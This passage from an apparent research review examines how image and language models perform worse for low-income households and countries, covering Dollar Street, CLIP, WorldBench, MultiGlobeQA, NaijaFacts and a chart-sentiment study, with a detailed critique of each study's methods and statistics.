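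Annotators in the annotation study rejected the label of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those they saw. Gustafson and colleagues suspected that these annotators might not know the objects, so they showed the disputed photographs to people in several other countries. Local knowledge made almost no difference, as people from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere 46.8%. Toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes attracted the most disagreement, with rejection rates of around 80% or more.

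Nwatu, Bai and colleagues put the mismatch higher, at 38%, but their figure relies on one AI model's judgement of object names, most of which other AI models had produced. With either figure, some of the measured gap comes from the labels, and nobody has worked out how much. This affects what the gap means, because a system that says "charcoal" when a blind person in Malawi points a phone at charcoal has not failed that person, even if its answer doesn't match the label.

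### CLIP scores by household income

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns an image or a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. It learned to make the arrows for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The CLIP score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a higher score means a closer match.

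Nwatu and colleagues scored every photograph in 2023 against a sentence with its label, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". They also measured recall. If Dollar Street has 200 photographs labelled "toilet paper", say, the researchers take the 200 photographs in the whole collection that best match the phrase. Recall is the share of the correctly labelled ones that make the cut. They sorted the photographs into four groups of roughly equal size by household income:

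| Homes | Monthly income | Average CLIP score | Recall, "toilet paper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $27 to $195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| Lower-middle | $195 to $685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| Upper-middle | $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| Rich | $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

Most of the difference in scores is at the bottom of the income range, and CLIP matched photographs from rich homes no better than those from upper-middle-income homes. Across all labels, recall for the poor group was only 13.5%. The toilet-paper figures are among the most extreme, but they are also the least fair test of CLIP, because the photographs from poor homes include grass, leaves and newspaper. Nwatu and colleagues say that CLIP could hardly be expected to match these. The pattern isn't confined to a few unusual labels, since 137 of the 199 labels with photographs from all four groups showed a similar bias towards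 richer homes.

Recall, unlike accuracy, also depends on how photographs rank against each other. Only a fixed number are retrieved, so a photograph from a poor home can be left out because photographs from rich homes scored higher, even if CLIP gave it a fairly high score.

This kind of competition happens when developers build new training sets. For LAION, a huge public collection of images from the web, developers discarded images whose CLIP score against their caption fell below 0.30. A filter like this will tend to remove more photographs of poor homes than of rich ones, so models trained on the remaining images will have even less chance to learn from poor homes.

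### Prompts that name a place, an income or a use

Rewording the text prompt is much cheaper than collecting new photographs. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) tested three ways to reword prompts for a multilingual model related to CLIP: translating them into a major local language, adding the name of a country ("a photo of cutlery from Cameroon"), or adding a phrase about wealth ("from a poor country").

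For photographs from the two lower-income groups of homes, translation into the local language gave worse results than English in 35 of 39 countries, probably because the model had seen less text in those languages. Naming the photograph's country improved results in 38 of 42 countries and raised average recall for these homes from 30.3% to 41.6%. The phrase "from a poor country" and its synonyms raised it only to 32.1%, while phrases about wealth and neutral phrases had no statistically significant effect.

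When the prompt named a low-income country, recall rose by 9.7 points for photographs from the poorest homes but fell by 22.5 points for those from the richest. Such a prompt is acceptable for someone who wants more pictures of Cameroonian kitchens, but it is not much use in a phone app that has to name an object without knowing whose home it is in.

In 2025, Nwatu and colleagues replaced the object's name in the prompt with its use, so that "bed" became "an object that provides a place to sleep". The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. But overall recall fell, partly because the model matched single words in the description. For example, CLIP retrieved dishes when the prompt described things that clean dishes. A prompt with both the name and the use worked better. For CLIP, it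 almost removed the relation between score and income, though recall for richer homes was slightly lower.

These experiments suggest that the models had learned more about objects in poor homes than their results with plain labels showed. They also support the worry about labels, because prompts that describe what an object is for more closely match the way Dollar Street chose its labels.

### Did better models close the gap?

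Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 models, from older classifiers to large versions of CLIP, on Dollar Street and GeoDE. GeoDE contains about 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which people in six regions took for the dataset, but it doesn't record incomes. They counted only each model's first answer and compared the best region with the worst, which were Europe and Africa respectively in both datasets.

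On Dollar Street, models that did better on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, had a wider accuracy gap between continents. Accuracy improved for both continents, but almost twice as fast for Europe, and the gap grew from 5.4 points to 19.1 across the range of models. Richards and colleagues correctly say that it "more than tripled", but that depends on starting from the weakest models, which did badly everywhere and so had little room for a gap. The increase is much smaller between the ResNets, a family of older models with an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model, with a gap of 17.0.

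The gap was smaller again on GeoDE, at 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict it. The gap may be smaller because GeoDE's contributors were given an object's name and chose what to photograph. At first they sent few stoves, because many did not think of their cooking equipment as a "stove". Objects unlike those a recognition system was trained on may therefore have been left out of the dataset.

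Neither larger models nor larger training sets narrowed the gap on either collection. Richards and colleagues also tried five standard techniques for making models more robust. Four narrowed the gap slightly on one collection but widened it on the other, and the fifth narrowed both gaps by less than two points each. Discouraging reliance on texture, which had helped with some low-income photographs in the annotation study, reduced the gap on GeoDE from 5.0 to 4.7 points but increased it on Dollar Street from 15.2 to 16.2.

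A fairly small amount of better-chosen training data can close at least part of the gap. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a label, on part of Dollar Street. Accuracy on the rest of Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Some of this improvement must come from the model learning Dollar Street's peculiar labels. But accuracy also rose on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

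The pattern has continued in newer work. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how well image models will perform on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs from homes with $210 to $1,841 a month. The models its method favoured were more accurate for both poorer and richer homes, but gained more points on the richer ones. The test left out the poorest homes, where earlier studies found the worst results.

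The gap still existed in 2026 in models that match images to labels. These results don't carry over directly to chatbots that accept images, because chatbots answer in their own words. A chatbot could describe a photograph as dried leaves that somebody may be using as toilet paper. That is arguably the best answer available, but it would be hard to score with a test that accepts only the Dollar Street label.

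### Household income or national income?

Dollar Street records each household's country and income, so it can help to separate their effects. The simplest way is to compare homes within one country. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 photographs from India and again found higher accuracy for richer homes. National income cannot explain this difference, because all the homes were in the same country.

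The comparison between Europe and Africa is much harder to interpret because the photographs from the two continents differ in household income. By Gustafson and colleagues' count, 55% of the African photographs come from low-income homes and 7% from high-income homes. Half of the European photographs come from high-income homes and none from low-income homes. A system that did worse in poor homes, regardless of country, would still show a gap between the continents.

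The 2024 study of prompts gives a way to look at both kinds of income together, because Nwatu and colleagues also sorted the countries by World Bank income group. They report recall with country names in the prompt and the change from the plain English prompt. Subtracting one from the other gives the recall for the plain prompt:

| Countries | Poorer homes (up to $685 a month) | Richer homes ($694 or more) |
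|---|---|---|
| Africa, low-income | 20.9% | 43.7% |
| Africa, lower-middle | 27.0% | 50.6% |
| Africa, upper-middle | 22.2% | 39.2% |
| Asia, lower-middle | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Asia, upper-middle | 33.1% | 51.9% |
| Asia, high-income | 45.0% | 48.1% |
| Americas, upper-middle | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| Americas, high-income | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| Europe, lower-middle | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| Europe, upper-middle | 36.4% | 43.9% |
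| Europe, high-income | no photographs | 39.8% |

The model did better on richer homes in all ten rows that have both figures, but among the richer homes, national income showed no consistent effect. Richer homes in Africa's low-income countries had higher recall than richer homes in Europe's high-income countries, and within Europe recall fell as national income rose. The United States and Canada, which make up the high-income row for the Americas, are the only case where rich homes in rich countries had a large advantage.

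Poorer homes seem to fare worse in Africa than elsewhere, but the income band is too wide to prove it. It runs from $27 to $685 a month, and living conditions vary enormously within it. The poorer homes from the United States, South Korea, Ukraine and Serbia are all above $195, whereas all those from five of Africa's eight low-income countries are below it. The African homes are poorer, so the table cannot show whether being in Africa makes any further difference.

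Several rows also depend on a single country. Ethiopia supplied all the richer homes in Africa's low-income group, Ukraine is the only lower-middle-income country in Europe's rows, and South Korea is the only high-income country in Asia's rows. Photographs from the same home resemble each other, so a few unusual homes could shift any of these figures by several points. Four of the countries in Asia's lower-middle row have since moved up an income group, in July 2026.

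On this evidence, household income matters for object recognition, and national income has no clear effect of its own. An audit that sorted Dollar Street by country alone would find a large gap and could easily attribute it to national income by mistake. The 2019 contrast between the United States and Somalia or Burkina Faso is an example. In the later release, every photograph from Somalia and Burkina Faso comes from a home in the poorest quarter of the collection, and none of the American photographs does.

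## Answering factual questions about rich and poor countries

An auditor can test a model with factual questions, such as how many people live in Chad, without needing photographs or judgments about what they show. Each question has one correct answer, unlike a request to rank countries by how friendly their people are, and the auditor can ask it in the same words about every country. Most researchers who have run such tests found that models know less about poor countries. The size of the gap depends heavily on which facts they asked for, and in one study the models knew more about poor countries than rich ones.

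### WorldBench

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for about 200 countries, including population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of people with electricity. It asked each model a standard question about each statistic for every country with data, a total of 2,225 questions per model. The models all came out in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen were small open models such as Llama-2 and Vicuna, and the other five were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and two versions of a model from the company Cohere, one of which could search the web.

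A model rarely gives a statistic exactly, so Moayeri and colleagues measured how far off it was:

error = |model's answer − true value| ÷ the larger of the two

Suppose a country has 20 million people. An answer of 25 million gets an error of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. An answer of 40 million gets 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and an answer of 10 million gets 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, so doubling and halving the true figure count the same. The error always lies between 0 and 1, so errors on populations in the millions can be averaged with errors on unemployment rates below 10%.

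The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones, which correspond to answers that are off by factors of about 1.5 and 1.9. Among regions, North America (the United States, Canada and Bermuda) had the lowest error, at 0.316, and sub-Saharan Africa the highest, at 0.461. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. The low-income group had the highest error for 18 of the 20 models.

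Error had little correlation with a country's population (−0.14) or total economic output (−0.19) and a somewhat stronger one with output per worker (−0.40), so models were not simply better informed about big countries.

### How much of the gap could come from the measurement?

Official figures for poor countries are often uncertain. Togo's census, for example, cut the country's population estimate by 11.7%. A model that gave the correct population would have scored an error of about 0.12 against the old estimate, nearly as large as the whole income gap of 0.134 in WorldBench. But few revisions are that large, and errors of this size would have to affect most poor countries and most of the 11 statistics to explain the gap.

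Moayeri and colleagues partly checked their ground truth, which uses three-year averages, by comparing it with the World Bank's single-year figures. The two differed by 0.056 on average, which shows how much the figures vary from year to year but not how wrong they are. The researchers acknowledge that the United Nations may publish a different number for the same thing, and a model that had learned that number would lose marks for it.

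Relative error is also larger when the true value is small, even if the model misses by the same amount. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If the country emits 10 tonnes and the model answers 10.1, the error is 0.01. Emissions per person are tiny in most low-income countries, and this was one of the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. For maternal deaths, though, rich countries have the small values. The share of energy from renewable sources also contributed heavily to the gaps, and it is high in many low-income countries because households burn wood. Small values can therefore explain some of the gap but not all of it.

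Some answers are also easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in Austria has electricity, so a model that has learned nothing about Austria can answer 100% and be right. To answer correctly for Chad, it must have learned the figure.

The prompt itself seems to have mattered more than Moayeri and colleagues suggest. Each prompt included an example with an answer for Switzerland. They reran the 15 open models with Colombia or Mali as the example instead:

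| Example country | Error, high-income countries | Error, low-income countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

Using Mali instead of Switzerland as the example cut the gap in error between rich and poor countries by more than half, though the paper calls the reduction slight. A small model that doesn't know a figure may guess something close to the one in the example, and Switzerland's figure is a better guess for Denmark than for Niger. Low-income countries still had the highest error with Mali as the example, so the gap is probably real but smaller than the headline numbers.

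### Questions answered from maps

For MultiGlobeQA, a set of geography questions published in August 2026, Böckling and colleagues took places from three large databases rather than from official statistics. Two of the databases were built from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Without adjustment, such a sample would consist largely of cities in rich countries, so the researchers sorted places into 12 cells, by four income groups and three levels of population density. They then drew up to 30 sets of places from each cell for every type of question and database.

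About 40% of the questions are about high-income countries and 18% about low-income ones. The answers are computed from a map made by volunteers, so they don't depend on national statistics offices, but they are only as accurate as the map. If volunteers have mapped only half the pharmacies in a town, the answer to "which pharmacies are within 5 km?" will be incomplete. This is more likely in poor countries, where volunteers have mapped less.

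The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and three open models: Google's Gemma 3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. None was among the best available. Most of the results come from a smaller set of about 5,000 questions. In one condition the models answered from memory, and in another they received the relevant database entries and could write and run code:

| | From memory | With facts and code |
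|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the four models | 2.0% to 22.7% | 45.3% to 61.6% |
| Lead of high-income over low-income countries | 1.0 to 5.8 points | 4.4 to 9.0 points |

The gap widened even though supplying the facts should have helped most where the models' knowledge was weakest. Calculating a distance from two pairs of coordinates is no harder for places in a poor country than for places in a rich one.

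There are good reasons not to conclude that models reason worse about poor countries. Questions about high-income countries came with about twice as many supplied facts on average, so Böckling and colleagues could not separate the effect of more evidence from that of familiarity. Extra facts were not always an advantage, because on 9% to 20% of questions the supplied material exceeded the amount of text the open models could take in at once.

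Accuracy also did not rise steadily with income. With facts and code, all four models did worst on low-income countries and best on one of the middle-income groups.

The scores from memory are a poor starting point for the comparison. None of the models matched the 28.8% accuracy of a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. The larger Qwen model gave a usable answer to only 7% of the questions and got 2.0% right overall, which left little room for a gap. Its accuracy was 1.0 point higher for questions about high-income countries. With facts and code, it got 55.0% right overall and the gap was 9.0 points. The gap grew ninefold in points but shrank from half of the model's overall accuracy to about a sixth.

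When the models had to search the databases themselves, Gemini scored 8.6 points higher on questions about high-income countries than on those about low-income countries, and the smaller Qwen model scored 1.2 points higher. The other two models did better on low-income countries, by 3.3 and 4.6 points, but those differences were within the variation between repeated runs.

When the models answered from memory, the lead did hold up on the full set of questions, at 1.1 to 3.1 points. Accuracy there differed between dense and sparse areas by no more than 0.2 points for three models and 1.1 points for the fourth, so the larger share of rural questions about rich countries is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much.

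The finding that language made little difference is weaker than it sounds. From memory, each model's accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across languages, but three of the four models got under 5% right in English, so their accuracy could not have fallen much in other languages. The researchers also translated only the questions and place names, leaving the instructions in English.

### Comparing groups that got different questions

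The income gaps in MultiGlobeQA are not simple differences between average scores, because the groups did not get the same mix of questions. Rich countries have more detailed maps, and a detailed map allows more questions about shapes and other things that models find hard. Böckling and colleagues corrected for this by standardisation, which means reweighting each group to the same mix of questions. An invented example shows why it matters:

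| | Hard questions | Easy questions | Raw score | Score with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 70% of questions, 40% correct | 30% of questions, 90% correct | 55% | 65% |
| Poor countries | 30% of questions, 35% correct | 70% of questions, 85% correct | 70% | 60% |

The model scores five points lower on poor countries than on rich ones for both hard questions (35% against 40%) and easy questions (85% against 90%). Its raw score is still higher for poor countries, because 70% of their questions are easy, compared with 30% for rich countries. The raw score is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55% for rich countries and 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 85% = 70% for poor countries. If each group had equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the scores would be 65% for rich countries and 60% for poor countries.

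In this example, any shared mix of questions gives a lead of five points, because the lead is the same for both kinds of question. Usually the lead differs between kinds, so the result depends on the mix the researcher chooses. Böckling and colleagues used the mix in the whole benchmark. Standardisation also corrects only for differences that the researcher has sorted the questions by. If distance questions about one group of countries are harder than distance questions about another, standardising by kind of question doesn't correct for that.

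Only one study found the opposite gap, and its mix of questions may help explain why. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked four open models for statistics about AI, such as numbers of patents, publications and laws, and counted answers within 10% of the true value as correct. The models were right 35.1% of the time for Africa and 24.4% for Europe. All four did better on the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, than on the Global North.

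Hung's 18 statistics cover very different sets of countries. Figures on the size of AI models and the computing power used to train them exist for at most 25 countries, and the tested models got only 1.8% of these questions right. Few of these questions can have been about African countries. The questions about African countries did include how many AI laws a country passed in 2023. The answer is probably zero for most of these countries, so a model can get it right without knowing anything about the country.

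Hung's statistical analysis controls for the broad theme of each question, and the odds of a wrong number were still only about half as high for Africa as for Europe. But the themes mix statistics that are easy to guess with ones that are not. Researchers would need to compare the continents within each statistic, leaving out the zeros, to show whether the lower odds reflect better knowledge of Africa or easier guesses.

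### Official statistics in newer models

The newest study, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), concerns Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, which are much stronger than those in the studies above. Experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics. Each model had to answer the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States without searching the web.

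In English, the eight models averaged about 50% on the two rich countries and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest got 66% to 79% on the rich countries but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria, which implies that the other five averaged in the thirties on the rich countries and about 15% on Nigeria. The gap is around 20 points for the weaker models and 40 to 50 for the strongest. Similarly, better image classifiers improved faster on photographs from Europe than on those from Africa.

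The language of the question affected accuracy less than the country it was about. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by nine points on average, compared with the 30-point gap between countries. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers asked in a Nigerian language but let the models reply in English, so the models were not failing because they lacked the right words. Asking about the rich countries in Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points, far more than the drop for any language in MultiGlobeQA.

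Afolabi and colleagues controlled the wording of the questions well, but not the sources of the answers as well. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single health survey report published in 2025, so a model that had not learned the contents of that report would fail most of the test. The researchers argue that recency is not the problem, because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but only three questions draw on that census, far too few to settle the matter. Some questions are also easier to answer for rich countries. The British and American sets include questions on water and sanitation, where an answer close to 100% is a safe guess.

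Afolabi and colleagues ran a larger test that does not depend on one report. They put 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries to Claude Opus 5, taking the statistics from the World Bank and an international programme of household surveys. The model answered 95.8% of the questions on culture and 97.7% of those on politics correctly, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. An audit limited to capitals, leaders and landmarks would therefore overstate how well the model knows Africa.

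This larger set includes no rich country, so it doesn't measure a gap between rich and poor. Models struggle with numerical questions about rich countries too. Afolabi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on counties in the United States in which models got 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. The grader was also strict. It accepted 89% for 88.9% but rejected near misses, which would have earned most of the credit under WorldBench's formula.

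Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models fail because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. If so, the gap depends less on how much people write about Nigeria than on how its statistics are published online. The models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom, even though the United States is far more prominent online.

### Events, lists and opinion surveys

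Other kinds of questions suggest a similar pattern, though their difficulty is less controlled. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found that models better recalled events in regions with larger economies, higher human development and more years of schooling. The events come from Wikipedia's yearly summaries, so the set omits places that lack such pages.

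*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey results with the actual results. The predictions were more accurate for countries with higher output per person, which accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. Internet access accounted for 8% to 24%. Richer countries also have more internet access, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

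In October 2026, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published *ListQA*, a set of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs nominated for a prize over several years. To score an answer, they match each item in the model's list to the closest item in the correct one and have another model judge each pair. Missing and invented items both lower the score. They tested 34 models, and the best score without extended reasoning was below 37%.

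Models did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia. This order doesn't follow wealth, since South America consists mostly of middle-income countries, while Asia includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The order is also uncertain because 78% of the questions are about North America, which leaves about 2,000 for the other five continents combined. The question writers chose popular topics from Wikipedia tables, and the topics they found for Africa may not have been as easy as those they found for Europe.

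Widely used tests of factual accuracy have the same imbalance. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, and found that 362 of them (8.4%) refer to the Global South, including 128 about Colombia. As with nationality in BBQ, a model's overall score is therefore a very poor measure of its accuracy on questions about the rest of the Global South.

### Does looking the answer up help?

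Many chatbots can now search the web, so a gap measured when models answer from memory may overstate the gap users experience. The most encouraging result, also one of the oldest, comes from WorldBench. Web search cut the average error of Cohere's model from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between its best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, about what sorting countries into four groups at random would produce. But this result covers only one model, and the task suited web search because the World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country on one website.

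Checking disputed claims is harder, because the evidence may exist only in local news. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since superseded, on 600 professionally fact-checked claims from six regions. The models assessed the claims on their own, with the ability to search Wikipedia, and with the fact-checkers' own article provided. They were more accurate on claims from the Global North in all three settings.

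Access to Wikipedia widened the gap, presumably because Wikipedia covers rich countries' politics more thoroughly. A gap remained even when models were given the correct article, which is more surprising and resembles the result with supplied facts in MultiGlobeQA. The scoring may be part of the explanation. It counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, so a model that sensibly answered "unclear" about an unfamiliar country lost as much as one that gave a confident wrong answer.

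Even with web search, the models in MultiGlobeQA answered 21.7% to 27.2% of the questions correctly, still below the baseline of 28.8%. Few web pages state the distance between two villages, so the models needed the map data itself.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with search draw on less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines do. It also cites earlier work in which Google search only slightly improved Gemini's accuracy on cultural questions.

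No published study seems to have compared income groups using the strongest models of late 2026 with web search. If Afolabi and colleagues are right about the PDF tables, such models should do much better on Nigerian statistics, because the survey report behind most of the answers is public and a model that opens it can read the figures. Search would help less with countries whose governments have not run a recent survey or have not put the results online.

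## The same chart described for different countries

A model can get every fact about a country right and still describe it unfairly. To detect this, researchers usually compare the tone of texts about different countries. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Narayanan Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write stories about people of different nationalities. They scored how positive each story was, grouped the nationalities by the country's economic status and number of internet users, and found that both were related to the stories' tone.

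In *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024), ChatGPT wrote texts about nationalities and then rated most of them as neutral. After the researchers showed it a few example ratings, it flagged some of the texts as offensive, mostly ones about African countries that were very poor or at war.

A gloomy story about a country at war may reflect the facts rather than bias. Mahbub and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 with a large test that kept each chart the same and changed the country named.

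### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with VisText, a collection of 12,441 charts with captions. They narrowed it to the 2,144 charts whose captions referred to a single country, then picked 100 of those by hand. Of the 100, 25 showed improvement, 25 showed decline, 25 showed little change and 25 showed strong fluctuations. Nearly half were about the economy and almost a third were about health. The researchers deleted the country names from the titles and axes but kept the numbers.

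They then chose 20 high-income, 20 middle-income and 20 low-income countries, and gave each model every chart under each country's name. In the prompt, they asked for a short summary of the trends and a "clearly positive or negative opinion" in exactly five sentences, "ensuring a polarized perspective". This is close to a forced choice, where the model must pick one of two options without declining or qualifying its answer.

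Mahbub and colleagues defend the prompt by pointing out that users often press a chatbot for a verdict. But few users ask for a polarized one, and the instruction can turn a slight leaning into a large difference. Suppose a model's opinions always score 9 or 3 out of 10, and it gives the favourable opinion on 80% of charts for one country and 70% for another. The averages are close, at 7.8 and 7.2, but on some charts the two countries will be six points apart.

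Three of the six models were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.5-Flash) and three were open (Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT). All were small or cheap, and newer models have since replaced them. Each of the six produced one response for every pairing of chart and country, which made 6,000 responses per model and 36,000 in all.

Two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, rated each opinion from 1 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive). Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three graduate students also rated 150 of the responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 with GPT-4o's. For the published version of November 2025, the researchers replaced the country's name with "Country X" in 100 responses and had them rated again. The new ratings correlated at 0.985 with the old ones.

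These checks are good evidence that the ratings follow the tone of the text, but weaker evidence that the judges ignored the country's name. If a judge had rated every text about an African country half a point too low, its ratings with and without the names would still have correlated almost perfectly. A better check would have been to compare the average rating of those texts with and without the names.

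### Which models favoured richer countries

Sixty countries make 1,770 possible pairs. For each pair, Mahbub and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between the two countries' scores on each chart, drops the charts with equal scores, and ranks the rest from the smallest difference to the largest. It then adds up the ranks of the charts that favoured each country. If the name makes no difference, the two totals should be about equal. The researchers counted a pair as different if chance alone would produce totals that unequal less than 5% of the time. They ran the same test on whole income groups:

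| Model | Country pairs that differed | High vs low income | High vs middle | Middle vs low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 788 (44.52%) | gap | gap | gap |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 505 (28.53%) | gap | none | gap |
| Phi-3.5 | 500 (28.25%) | gap | gap | gap |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 469 (26.50%) | gap | gap | none |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 285 (16.10%) | none | none | none |
| Qwen2-VL | 259 (14.63%) | none | none | none |

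Where there was a gap, the richer group tended to get the higher scores. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant gap between any two income groups.

The percentages give the share of country pairs whose scores differed, not the share of biased responses or the amount of bias against poor countries. Of the 1,770 pairs, 570 consist of two countries in the same income group, such as France and Japan, and a pair counts even if the poorer country got the better scores. About 89 pairs would differ by chance even if names had no effect.

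All six models have well over 89 significant pairs, but a few unusual countries can raise the total a lot because each country appears in 59 pairs. If five countries had scores that differed significantly from those of the other 55, that alone would produce 275 significant pairs. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Qwen2-VL had about that many, so they may have treated a handful of countries differently and the rest much alike.

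Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote the summaries that praised Australia's falling unemployment and called South Sudan's "alarming". Mahbub and colleagues present them as a sign that a model without a significant gap can still be biased in particular cases. That is possible, but they ran all the models at a setting that lets the output vary at random and collected only one response for each chart and country. Anyone who searches 6,000 such responses will find some striking contrasts by chance. To show that the country names caused this contrast, the researchers would have had to repeat the two prompts many times.

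### How large is the gap, and how certain?

The study's tables show which gaps were statistically significant but give no average scores for the income groups, so readers can't tell whether rich countries scored 0.1 or 2 points higher.

They do give a z-value for each comparison, which measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, but these values can't be right. For Gemini-1.5-Flash's comparison of high- and low-income countries, the z-value is −26.70 and the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, is 0.72. A p-value of 0.72 corresponds to a z-value of about ±0.4, while a z-value of −26.70 corresponds to a p-value near zero. The published version repeats the figures from the August preprint.

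The z-values seem to have been calculated as if all 2,000 pairs of matched scores differed, while the p-values leave out the ties, as the test requires. This would explain the mismatch. If so, the reported values imply that GPT-4o-mini gave unequal scores in about 1,100 of its 2,000 comparisons between high- and low-income countries. The study also breaks these comparisons down by trend and, separately, by chart type, and the same calculation gives a total of about 1,100 for each breakdown. That would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong, so the p-values are probably correct and readers can ignore the z-values.

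The same calculation gives a rough measure of the gap's size. For GPT-4o-mini, the comparisons that favoured the high-income country received about 68% of the total ranks, where 50% would mean no gap. The figure was about 83% for charts that showed an improvement and about 60% for charts that showed a decline. GPT-4o-mini mostly described declines negatively whatever the country's income, but it was much more likely to describe improvements positively if the country was rich.

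A more serious problem is that the test treats the 2,000 scores in each income group as independent, although they come from only 20 countries. If a model tends to write gloomily about Somalia, this will lower many of Somalia's 100 scores at once. Statisticians correct for such clustering with a formula:

effective number of scores = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of scores, m is the number per country, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between countries. The study doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.05, the 2,000 scores would carry as much information as about 336 independent ones (2,000 ÷ 5.95). The gap between high- and low-income countries would still be clear for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3.5, but borderline for LLaVA-NeXT and no longer significant for Claude-3-Haiku. A simpler and safer test would average each country's scores and compare the 20 high-income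 averages with the 20 low-income ones.

The choice of countries also makes it hard to say that income caused the gap. Mahbub and colleagues took the high-income countries with the largest total economies, except South Korea, so that group consists of large or famous countries and leaves out ones like Malta and Barbados. Of the 20 low-income countries, 19 are in Africa and the other is Afghanistan, while neither of the richer groups includes an African country. Several of the low-income countries have also had long wars. A model that wrote more darkly about Africa, war zones or countries that rarely appeared in its training data would produce the same results as one that wrote more darkly about poor countries.

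Adding Ghana and Botswana, both middle-income, would have helped to separate the effect of being in Africa from the effect of being poor. The existing middle group could help to separate the effect of fame from that of income, since it includes well-known countries (China, India and Brazil) and little-known ones (Tuvalu, Palau and Kiribati). The researchers have published their data, so others could make this comparison.

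### When circumstances justify a different reading

The study assumes that an unbiased model would respond in much the same way whichever country's name it was given. But the same line on a chart can mean different things in different countries, and a reader who knows a country's circumstances may rightly draw different conclusions from it. A good economist, for example, would not give identical opinions on public debt in Belgium and Somalia.

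The objection is right about some of the charts. Governments of poor countries usually pay more interest and often borrow in foreign currencies, so the same ratio of debt to national output can be more dangerous for them. The objection also applies to population growth. Mahbub and colleagues print two of GPT-4o-mini's responses to a chart of a population rising to about 40 million. The response for France, rated 10, described the growth as good for the economy. The one for Afghanistan, rated 3, described the extra people as a risk that could overwhelm the country's limited resources. Both opinions are too simple, but it is reasonable to worry more about schools and water supplies in Afghanistan than in France.

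Unemployment is an intermediate case. Where there are no unemployment benefits, few people can afford to be out of work, so a low rate may hide a lot of badly paid labour. A careful reader might give South Sudan less credit than Australia for the same fall in unemployment, but would still have no reason to be alarmed by the small fluctuations.

The objection fails for other charts. A falling poverty rate is good news in any country. GPT-4o-mini's response for Switzerland attributed it to effective policies and got a 10. Its response for South Sudan treated "the fluctuations and recent decline" in poverty as signs of economic instability and got a 2.

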